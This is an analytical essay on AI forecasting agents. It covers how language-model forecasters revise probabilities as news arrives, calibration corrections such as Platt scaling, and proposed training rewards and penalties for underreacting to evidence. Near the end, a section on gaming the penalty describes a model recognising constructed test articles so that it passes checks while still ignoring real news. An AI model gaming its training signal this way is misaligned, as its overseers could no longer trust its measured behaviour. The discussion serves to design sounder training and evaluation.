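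In early runs, models from DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and left them unchanged as the days passed, so Goel and colleagues had to add instructions that encouraged updating. DeepSeek V4 Pro then revised its forecasts on almost every question and improved substantially from a weak start. GLM 5.1 revised least and did poorly, although it rarely gave a wrong answer a high probability. Five models are too few to show that frequent revision makes forecasts more accurate, and DeepSeek had more early mistakes to correct.

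New evidence clearly improved GPT 5.5's forecasts. When the researchers stopped adding articles after the first day, its final accuracy was 17.9 percent, compared with 24.8 percent in the ordinary run. It still kept revising its forecasts, grew more confident, and ended with a score below zero. Some of its revisions in the ordinary run may therefore have come from rethinking old evidence rather than from reading new articles.

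Goel and colleagues also asked GPT 5.5 each question one day before it resolved, without showing it any earlier forecast. Accuracy rose to 31.2 percent, or about 21 more correct answers. They conclude that the agent adapts inefficiently when news arrives gradually. However, the agent without earlier forecasts could also concentrate on one question, while the agent that followed the news for weeks had hundreds to manage. Although the top answer was right more often in the new forecasts, their probabilities did not score better overall.

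In another experiment, every agent started from the first forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, but no agent reached a score of zero by the end, even though the agents could see their negative scores. Goel and colleagues attribute this to anchoring.

The agents may also have stayed near the bad forecasts partly because they were instructed, in this setup, not to forecast a question again from scratch without specific new evidence. This is good advice when the current forecast already reflects the old evidence. But an agent that inherits a forecast of 10 percent when the old articles support 40 percent should change it without waiting for a new article.

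All three models tested without a memory of written notes did worse than they did with one. Agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier forecast when they found only weak or outdated evidence, instead of overreacting to it. But they sometimes treated their old notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

FutureSim does not calculate a reference update, so it can't show how much any agent should have changed its forecast. At most, it compares forecasts with a few Polymarket prices. On the Nepal question, GPT 5.5's forecasts moved in the same direction as the market but slightly later. The archive contained no social media posts, so the delay may only mean that traders heard the news first.

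### A written belief, revised at every search

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, studies revision over a much shorter period, a single research session. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster keeps a written *belief state* containing a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. At each step, it searches the web, opens a page or fetches data, then revises the belief state after seeing the result. It submits a forecast after at most ten steps, and Murphy averages the forecasts from five sessions per question. The model writes each new probability directly rather than calculating it with Bayes' rule.

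Murphy tested the belief state by removing it, while leaving the agent its tools and the full record of its searches. The test used 400 ForecastBench instances, each a question paired with a forecast date, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better:

| Model | Without belief state | With belief state | Change on market questions |
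|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | −0.6 |

The two Gemini models performed 2 to 3 points worse without the belief state, but removing it did not measurably hurt GPT-5.4. On market questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score was 0.045 without it and 0.025 with it.

Murphy does not know why the belief state helps. One clue is that the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five forecasts for the same market question was 3 percentage points with the belief state and 9 without it. But the prompt also contained the market price, and copying that price would have scored 81.5 on these questions, compared with 78.9 for the agent without a belief state. An agent could have made about half of the gain just by keeping its forecasts closer to the price, without using the evidence any better.

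Murphy also tried calculating the updates explicitly. On 80 questions, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. The ratio of the two ratings *r* stood in for the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \alpha\sum_t \log\frac{r_t(\text{yes})+0.5}{r_t(\text{no})+0.5}.$$

The best version scored 65.7, while the written belief state scored 70.4 on the same search results and the prior alone scored 63.1. The weight α corresponds to *b* in Grether's formula. It would be 1 under Bayes' rule, but the best value was 0.35, which Murphy chose on the same 80 questions. A low weight makes sense when search results repeat each other or the ratings are unreliable.

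But a low weight also weakens strong evidence. The ratings can't produce a likelihood ratio above 10.5/0.5, or 21, and a weight of 0.35 reduces that to 2.9. Even an announcement that a merger was complete could then raise a 10 percent forecast to only 24 percent. This may be one reason the written updates did better.

### Why the AIA Forecaster pushes its answers outwards

According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models hedge. When an event's true probability is 85 percent, they often answer something like 60. In one example, a model estimated a 62 percent chance that a bond index would rise, listed some general risks and trimmed its answer to 60. The AIA Forecaster therefore adjusts its final probability by a method called Platt scaling:

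$$\text{final log-odds} = \sqrt{3}\times\text{original log-odds}.$$

The multiplier turns a forecast of 60 percent into 67 and 85 into 95, and leaves 50 unchanged. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The developers took the multiplier from earlier research instead of fitting it to these questions, so overfitting does not explain the gain.

The correction implies milder hedging than the example of 85 and 60 suggests. If √3 were exactly the right multiplier, the log-odds of the original forecasts would have been 58 percent of their correct values, and a forecast that should have been 85 percent would have come out as 73 percent. Turning 60 percent into 85 percent would take a multiplier of 4.3, while the best multiplier for these questions was 2.27.

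*AIA Forecaster* suggests that the hedging comes from training on human feedback. But stretching also improved the median forecast of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, with a best multiplier of 1.72. A combined forecast can be too cautious even if none of the forecasters hedge. Suppose two forecasters start at 50 percent and each reads a different, independent report with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each correctly answers 80 percent, so their average is 80 percent, but someone who had read both reports would answer 94 percent. The AIA Forecaster averages ten runs that may have found different articles, so its combined forecast could be too cautious for the same reason.

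Other systems don't need the correction. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts. GPT 5.5 in FutureSim probably erred in the opposite direction. It gave a probability of at least 50 percent to 27 percent of its wrong final answers. Even if it gave all its correct answers a probability that high, only about 55 percent of its answers at that level were right. Moving its probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent would probably have made them worse.

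### Hedging and slow revision

A hedging forecaster fully accounts for the evidence but reports a probability too close to 50 percent. A slow forecaster's probability lags behind the evidence. Suppose the correct probability of a merger starts at 10 percent, rises to 50 percent after a newspaper reports talks in week 1, and rises to 90 percent when the companies confirm the talks in week 2. No relevant news arrives after that.

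In the table, the hedging forecaster always reports half the correct log-odds. The slow forecaster moves halfway, in log-odds, from its last forecast to the correct one. The stretched columns double each forecast's log-odds.

| Week | Correct | Hedging | Hedging, stretched | Slow | Slow, stretched | Multiplier the slow forecast needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 1 |
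| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 63% | 75% | 4 |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 86% | 97% | 1.2 |

Doubling the log-odds fully corrects the hedging forecasts but makes the slow ones worse on average, raising their mean squared distance from the correct probability from 0.029 to 0.039. No other fixed multiplier can correct the slow forecasts either, because the multiplier that would correct them jumps from 0 to 4 within a week. Stretching the log-odds also never moves a forecast across 50 percent. If a forecaster stayed at 10 percent while the merger became likely, doubling would move its forecast to 1.2 percent. *AIA Forecaster* acknowledges that stretching generally pushes forecasts on the wrong side of 50 percent further in the wrong direction.

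The update ratio doesn't distinguish slow updating from hedging. In week 1, both forecasters move by log 3 when the evidence warrants log 9, a ratio of 0.5, even though the hedging one arrives at the correct answer. With outcomes from many questions, a researcher could first find the multiplier that best corrects the forecasts, then check whether the last revision still predicts the remaining error. The revision would still predict the error if the forecaster were slow, but not if it only hedged.

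The AIA Forecaster researches each question from scratch, so it has no earlier forecast of its own to revise. Its gain from stretching is therefore not evidence that it revises slowly.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first named AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

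On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting competition, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth, and that the developer of the winning AI had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

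These results provide little evidence about how forecasts change over time. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters on ForecastBench answer each market question only once. They do see a market price that is ten days old, so the questions are a small test of whether forecasters can use later news to improve on that price. The market's own Brier score improved from 0.084 to 0.077 over those ten days. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the newer price. This is not necessarily a failure to update, because ForecastBench ran its own models without access to news until at least late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

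The Metaculus Cup is a better test because it rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for longer. A forecaster that reacted slowly to everything would lose points every day. But a bot can avoid anchoring on its old forecast by researching the question from scratch each day. Good results therefore show that a system keeps its forecasts current, but not that the underlying model revises an existing forecast well.

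This success is compatible with the underreaction that Yuan and colleagues reported, on weak evidence, in small models that saw only headlines. The leading systems use much larger models, search repeatedly and often combine several forecasts. They could also underreact sometimes and keep their rank. If a system answered 25 percent instead of the correct 50 on one question in ten, and gave the correct probability on the rest, its expected Brier score would be only 0.006 worse, which is about what the AIA Forecaster gained from stretching its answers.

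### Failing to search and failing to update

An agent can respond only to evidence that it finds. The AIA Forecaster was tested on live prediction markets with and without search, with the market price hidden in both cases. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search is worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50 percent every time. The agent without search had no recent news, so its poor score can't be attributed to underreacting to news.

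In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 was twice as accurate when it chose its own series of searches as when it ran a single search for the question's title. Agents also can't always read web pages that people can, especially pages that rely on JavaScript, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

An agent that fails to find news can have the same average forecast as one that updates too little on it. Suppose news should raise the forecasts on 100 questions from 10 to 50 percent. One agent finds the news on 60 questions, updates fully on those and leaves the rest at 10 percent. Another finds the news on every question but moves each forecast only 60 percent of the way. Both average 34 percent, so the average alone doesn't show whether an agent needs to search better or give the evidence more weight.

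The individual forecasts would distinguish the two agents in this simple case, since the first agent's are all at 10 or 50 percent and the second's are all at 34 percent. Real news varies in strength, so researchers also need the agent's record of searches and pages. If the model never received the relevant article, they can add it to the same prompt and ask again, as experimenters do with fabricated articles. If the forecast then moves far enough, the original failure was in the search.

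The two failures can also cause each other. Goel and colleagues told agents to skip questions with no new evidence, but an agent often has to search to find out whether there is any. An agent that is too sure of its forecast may not search, and so miss a relevant article. Its search record would show that it missed the article, but not that overconfidence was the cause.

Even a written probability at every step can mislead. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one session, the agent's forecast rose to 65 percent after it read about the executive order that renamed the gulf. The forecast stayed there for seven steps, while the agent found signs that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The agent took these signs into account only when it submitted its answer, dropping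 to 28 percent with no new search result. The site did not make the change in time. A step-by-step analysis would find no response to the evidence when it arrived, then a large update without new evidence.

The belief state could help by improving the agent's searches or by improving how it uses the results. Murphy notes that writing down open questions may help the agent search better, but could not test this in the existing setup. Giving the model the same sequence of search results with and without a belief state would distinguish the two explanations, because the gain would persist only if the belief state improves how the model uses evidence.

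## Training forecasters to respond to evidence

An agent that finds the right article may still give it too little weight, and training might correct that. When questions resolve soon enough to train on their outcomes, a proper scoring rule already rewards a forecaster for responding to evidence. The outcomes of questions about 2040 aren't known yet, so training on them requires a different reward, one that a forecaster can't earn by never changing its forecast.

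### Rewards based on outcomes

In the merger example, the newspaper report has an 18 percent chance of appearing. A forecaster that says 10 percent whether or not it appears has an expected Brier score of 0.090. One that follows Bayes' rule, moving to 50 percent if the report appears and to 1.2 percent if it does not, has an expected score of 0.055. Ignoring the evidence worsens the expected score by 0.035. If a forecaster moves only a fraction *k* of the way from 10 percent to the Bayesian forecast, its expected score is worse than the Bayesian one by (1 − *k*)² times 0.035, so moving halfway removes three quarters of the gap. The scoring rule rewards the full update, but the incentive to move further weakens as the forecaster gets closer to it.

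In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The prompts included summaries of articles published before the forecast date. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made answers that scored above the average for that question more likely.

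The standard version of this method also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues omitted that step because it distorts the incentives of a proper scoring rule, and the omission matters for updating. Suppose the correct forecast after the report is 50 percent, and half of the answers say 50 while the other half say 25. The answers of 25 score better by 0.19 if the merger fails, and the answers of 50 score better by 0.31 if it happens. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the correct answer scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the two margins equal, so training would no longer favor 50 over 25.

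All five rules reward honesty, but they differ in which missed updates cost most. If a forecaster says *p* when the correct probability *q* is higher, its expected cost is

$$\int_p^q (q-c)\,w(c)\,dc,$$

where the weight *w*(*c*) depends on the rule. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, has much more weight near 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, failing to raise a forecast from 0.1 to 10 percent costs a sixteenth as much as failing to raise it from 10 to 50. Under the log score it costs about 72 percent as much. Of the two rules from the "beta" family, Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50 percent.

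| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a "yes" above a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

Every reward improved the Brier score. The differences between the best four are small, and each result in the table comes from a single training run, so their order may be due to chance. In a statistical breakdown, the Brier reward appeared to add the most relevant information to the forecasts, while the log reward appeared to reduce random variation the most. That difference persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training for those two rewards.

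These scores don't show that the trained models gave news more weight. If the calibration errors were about the same size at every probability level, better calibration would account for roughly 40 percent of the gain from the Brier reward. Only 28.5 percent of the test questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. A model could learn that most such questions resolve no without making more use of the articles. Testing the original and trained models with and without the articles would show whether training increased their reliance on them.

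Outcomes are also noisy. According to Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a model trained on outcomes for too long may drift towards forecasts of 0 or 100 percent, because a lucky extreme guess earns a high reward even if the reasoning behind it is poor. They suggest using market prices as additional targets, including prices from after the forecast date. A later price can work because of the martingale property. In the merger example, the later correct forecast is 50 or 1.2 percent and averages 10 percent, as the outcome does, but has only 39 percent of the outcome's variance. However, a model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes, including any tendency to underreact.

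### Instructions in the prompt

Telling a model to avoid bias is much easier than training it to, but seems to do little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions from ForecastBench. Warnings against anchoring and overconfidence changed the Brier score by 0.001 or less. Asking for the frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014, but this improvement was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

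The prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030. It also moved the average forecast to 20 points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 under the plain prompt. In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a prompt written by superforecasters worsened the score by 0.023. That prompt told the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each was true, and then give final odds.

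The plain prompt contained only the question, so a model told to update had to supply its own evidence and may have double-counted what it already knew. The experiment is weak evidence about whether such instructions would help a model that had just read a news article. Current models may also follow such instructions better.

### Why a martingale penalty is not enough

For questions without outcomes, a trainer could penalise violations of the martingale property by the squared difference between the present forecast and the average of the possible later ones. In the merger example, the penalty is zero for a Bayesian and for a forecaster that always forecasts 10 percent. A conservative forecaster with *b* = 0.5 has later forecasts that average 7.4 percent, so its penalty is (0.100 − 0.074)², or about 0.0007. It is penalised even though it responds to the report, while the constant forecaster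 ignores the report and is not penalised.

Training on this penalty could make underreaction worse. Between *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, the penalty is largest at about *b* = 0.45. A forecaster with *b* = 0.6 reduces the penalty by updating more, but one with *b* = 0.3 reduces it by updating less, until the forecaster stops updating altogether.

A careless estimate of the penalty creates a further bias against updating. If the trainer samples one possible later forecast and squares its distance from the present one, the expected result is the true penalty plus the variance of the later forecasts. For the Bayesian that variance is 0.035, about 50 times the penalty that the conservative forecaster should pay. Gögl and colleagues avoid this by sampling two later forecasts independently and multiplying their differences from the present one:

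$$(p_{\text{now}}-p_a)(p_{\text{now}}-p_b).$$

This product's expected value equals the squared difference between the present forecast and the average later forecast, so large updates add no penalty if they average to zero.

Gögl and colleagues' full training objective has three parts. The first scores predictions made from complete data against real targets, so a forecaster that never changes its prediction does badly. The second trains a network to generate plausible values for missing data. The third, the martingale penalty, pulls the prediction made from partial data towards the average prediction across those plausible completions. In the merger example, training on real targets would move the model's forecast towards 50 percent with the report and 1.2 percent without it, and the penalty would move its forecast beforehand towards 10 percent. They report better calibration and robustness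 when data were missing, on time series, tables and images, but they did not test language models.

Applying this to news would require a generator that produces possible articles at the right rates. If the generator produced the merger report half the time instead of 18 percent, a perfect forecaster's later forecasts would average 26 percent. The penalty would then push the forecaster's correct forecast of 10 percent upwards.

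In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim and colleagues use a related penalty to reduce the drift they found when models answer the same question repeatedly. They train the model's earlier answers to match the probabilities it gives several answers later, which they hold fixed as the target. They sometimes add a small term to correct for having few samples, but their objective has no separate term for accuracy. The model avoids becoming a constant forecaster because it starts out with sensible answers and only its early answers move towards the later ones.

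The training greatly reduced drift on all three benchmarks, although the training questions came from only one of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered common-sense questions about as accurately as before. The effect on calibration was mixed. On science exam questions, the original model's calibration error was 0.125 when it answered once. After training, the error was 0.085 with five sampled answers in the prompt and 0.194 with one. No new evidence arrived between answers in this experiment, so a constant forecast was correct. The training objective would not require the model to respond to new evidence if it did arrive.

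### A penalty for ignoring evidence

To catch a constant forecaster, a penalty has to include evidence that ought to move the forecast. The penalty below is a construction, not a tested method. The trainer asks the same question under several prompts. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the forecast with no article, *p*<sub>+</sub> the forecast after decisive evidence for the event, and *p*<sub>−</sub> the forecast after decisive evidence against it. The term for decisive evidence is

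$$D=\max(0,\;0.95-p_+)^2+\max(0,\;p_--0.05)^2.$$

The penalty is zero if the forecast is at least 95 percent in one case and at most 5 percent in the other. A forecaster that always forecasts 50 percent misses each target by 45 points, so its penalty is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. No other constant forecast has a lower penalty, because moving towards one target means moving away from the other. Always forecasting 10 percent, for example, gives a penalty of 0.725.

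The decisive term alone would tolerate a model that moved its forecast after reading anything at all. A second term therefore penalises movement on a placebo article:

$$N=(p_{\text{placebo}}-p_0)^2.$$

Random variation inflates this term even when the article has no effect. To make independent errors average out, the trainer can run both prompts twice, take the difference between their forecasts each time, and multiply the two differences, as Gögl and colleagues do with their samples.

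The last term is the expected-evidence check, with *r* as the probability that the report appears:

$$E=\big(p_0-[\,r\,p_{\text{report}}+(1-r)\,p_{\text{no report}}]\big)^2.$$

The next table gives all three terms for the merger example. Decisive articles have likelihood ratios of 1,000 and 1/1,000, and every forecaster starts at 10 percent except the one that always predicts 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Decisive | Placebo | Expected evidence | Total |
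|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Constant 10% | 0.725 | 0 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Bayesian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative (*b* = 0.5) | 0.029 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| Overreacting (*b* = 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Base-rate neglect (*a* = 0.5) | 0 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.027 |

Constant forecasters now pay the most, but a forecaster that overreacts pays almost nothing. Most news is far from decisive, so the penalty also needs to cover evidence of ordinary strength. If an article has a target likelihood ratio Λ, a graded term compares the update with log Λ:

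$$G=\big(\operatorname{logodds}(p_{\text{report}})-\operatorname{logodds}(p_0)-\log\Lambda\big)^2.$$

This equals (*u* − 1)²(log Λ)², where *u* is the update ratio. For the merger report, with Λ = 9, a constant forecaster receives a penalty of 4.8, and forecasters with *b* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5 each receive 1.2. A placebo article has Λ = 1. These penalties are on a different scale from the earlier terms, so the graded term would need a smaller weight.

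Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a news report, so a range is safer than a single target. If a trainer thinks the merger report's ratio is between 3 and 20, training should not penalize any forecast from 25 to 69 percent. A constant forecaster would still receive a penalty. But the conservative forecaster, which answers 25 percent, is just inside the range and would receive none, so a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to correct moderate underreaction.

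The graded term does not depend on where the forecast starts, so a model that wrongly began at 50 percent and moved to 90 would receive no penalty. The trainer should therefore combine the penalty with a proper scoring rule on questions that do resolve, and hope that what the model learns there carries over to questions that don't. It would also make sense to hold *p*<sub>0</sub> fixed when training on the graded term. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by shifting its forecast before the report instead of responding better to it.

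### What researchers have trained

The closest existing method to the graded term rewards a model for matching a known probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 − (*p* − *p*\*)², where *p*\* is the correct probability. The correct answer therefore always earns the highest reward. In the merger example, an answer of 50 percent after the report would earn 1 and an answer of 25 percent would earn 0.94, whether or not the merger went ahead.

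They trained separate versions for three tasks: inferring a probability from a table of 300 cases, forecasting hail from a weather model built by experts, and diagnosing infections from artificial clinical notes. The mean squared error of the stated probabilities fell by 0.072, 0.130 and 0.089.

Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. On the hail task, the model also had to decide whether to issue a warning, given the harm a false alarm or a missed storm would do. Sun and colleagues measured how far each decision fell short of the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on probabilities, acting on the stated probabilities would have cut this shortfall by 0.125. The shortfall fell by only 0.024 when the model was asked for its decision in a separate conversation, and by 0.111 when it could see the probability it had just stated. Training on decisions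 alone cut the shortfall by 0.184 in separate conversations but barely improved the probabilities. A penalty on stated forecasts might likewise change what an agent writes down without much changing how it acts.

The gains carried over to costs that were absent from training. Sun and colleagues left open whether learning to judge evidence in one domain improves judgement in another, a transfer that a general forecaster would need.

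Qiu and colleagues introduced *Bayesian teaching*, in which a language model learns to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user with unknown preferences, then sees which flight the user wanted. One version of the model learned from the program's recommendations and another from the user's true choices. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on true choices. Before this training, the model's agreement was close to the 33 percent expected by chance.

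The user's true choice resembles the outcome of a forecasting question, because it depends partly on things the evidence has not yet revealed. The program's recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far, so it is a less noisy training target. The model trained on the recommendations also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and its last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the model trained on users' true choices.

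Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the user's preferences in the models' internal activity. Both trained versions represented them, but the one taught by the program did so more accurately and made better use of them. Transferring its internal beliefs into the other version improved that version's recommendations, though not to the same level. According to *BASIL*, the benefits that Qiu and colleagues found appeared to extend beyond the task they trained on. No such program exists for real news, so a trainer would have to use a market or a stronger forecaster as the teacher.

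A model's own answers can also serve as training data. *BASIL* trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways to give the answers that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own prior and likelihoods. BayesSFT fine-tunes the model on 600 of its own most consistent answers. BayesDPO trains it to prefer the more consistent of two answers. Both methods reduced inconsistency with Bayes' rule on tasks about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

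BayesSFT and BayesDPO had mixed effects on the model's tendency to defer to users. When the user stated an opinion, the original model's log-odds moved towards it by 1.16, enough to raise a forecast from 10 to 26 percent. BayesSFT reduced this shift to 0.78, and BayesDPO reduced it to 0.70. With five sampled answers per question, however, BayesSFT raised the shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34.

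Training a model to be consistent is risky if it already underreacts to evidence, because a model that treats a report as uninformative can leave its forecast unchanged and still be consistent. Selecting the most consistent answers might even favour examples in which the evidence made little difference.

Lee and colleagues propose training forecasters on invented events to stop them from relying on remembered outcomes. A trainer would take a real past event, such as a successful rocket launch, and choose a date when its outcome was still uncertain. A language model would then write news suggesting that the launch would fail. The forecaster would read real articles from before that date and invented ones from after it. If the launch had a 60 percent chance of success on that date, the trainer would mix real and invented endings so that about 60 percent were successes.

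This could give a trainer pairs of examples with the same question but different news, which are required for a penalty on ignoring evidence. A forecaster that gave the same answer to both versions would be wrong on at least one. But the invented articles might point to the outcome more clearly than real news does, because whoever writes them already knows it. A forecaster trained on them could then learn to overreact to ordinary reports. Lee and colleagues did not test the proposal.

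Turtel and colleagues' outcome rewards are the only method in this section with results on real news questions. The conversation task in *BASIL* also involves prediction, but GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence, and the model was told to suppose it was true.

### Ways to game the penalty

A model could satisfy the decisive term by moving its forecast to match any confident text. That would worsen an existing weakness, since fabricated articles already reverse most forecasts in strong models. The target of 95 percent also assumes very reliable evidence. A forecast that starts at 10 percent should reach 95 percent only if the likelihood ratio is at least 171, so the source must publish such a report in at most one in 171 cases where the event will not happen. For a forecast that starts at 1 percent, the ratio must be at least 1,881.

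The trainer should therefore use the decisive term only when the prompt stipulates that something has happened or the source is reliable enough. In other prompts, the trainer should attribute the same article to a weak source and penalise forecasts that are too high. If a website publishes false merger reports for one in ten companies that will not merge, its report can raise a forecast from 10 percent to at most 53 percent. A forecast of 95 percent would then incur a penalty of (0.95 − 0.53)², or about 0.18. The training set should also contain unsupported opinions, such as a user's statement that the merger will happen.

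Outcome rewards do not teach a model to doubt false reports if every training article is genuine. Turtel and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt to treat established facts in the articles as true, which is sensible for vetted news but gives the model no practice in doubting a report. Adding fabricated articles that favor one outcome or another regardless of what happened would reduce the reward a model earns by trusting every article.

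A model might also learn to recognise the test articles and respond to them correctly while still ignoring real news. This is plausible, since models can often identify a fabricated passage when they know one is present. Lee and colleagues suggest checking that invented articles match the style of real ones. A trainer could also train a separate classifier to distinguish test articles from real news. If the classifier succeeds, the forecaster can probably tell them apart too.

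Placebo and decisive articles should come from the same writer and have the same length and format, so that the model can tell only from the content whether to update its forecast. Some prompts should use genuine articles, and the final evaluation should use real news not used in training. A model that passes the constructed tests but lags behind the market on real news may have learned to recognise the tests.

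The last danger is that the forecaster copies the errors of the judge, the person or model that sets the target likelihood ratios. Suppose a judge gives the merger report a ratio of 9, but the newspaper often prints baseless rumours and the true ratio is 7/3. The correct forecast is 21 percent. Compared with that forecast, a model that learned from the judge to forecast 50 percent would add 0.086 to its expected Brier score, while one that ignored the report and stayed at its prior of 10 percent would add only 0.011.

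Errors of this kind are likely. In *BASIL*, two annotators checked whether the machine-written evidence was coherent, plausible and supportive of the intended outcome. They approved 92 percent of the evidence for the moral questions but only 77 percent for the conversations. A penalty would have trained the model to update on the rejected evidence as well.

Even a computed answer can rest on an assumption that the forecaster had no reason to make. Sun and colleagues tested existing models on a task in which the probability of an outcome depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt did not include this information. A model could reasonably have relied on past cases with exactly the same features. When the researchers judged the models' decisions against an answer based on those cases, the average excess cost fell by 18 percent with three features and 25 percent with five.

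The trainer can check the judge using resolved questions. The trainer collects reports to which the judge gave a likelihood ratio of 9, on questions where the forecast correctly started at 10 percent, and counts how many of the events happened. If about half happened, the ratings were right on average. If 21 percent happened, the real ratio was about 2.4, and the trainer should lower the targets before using them on questions that will not resolve for years.
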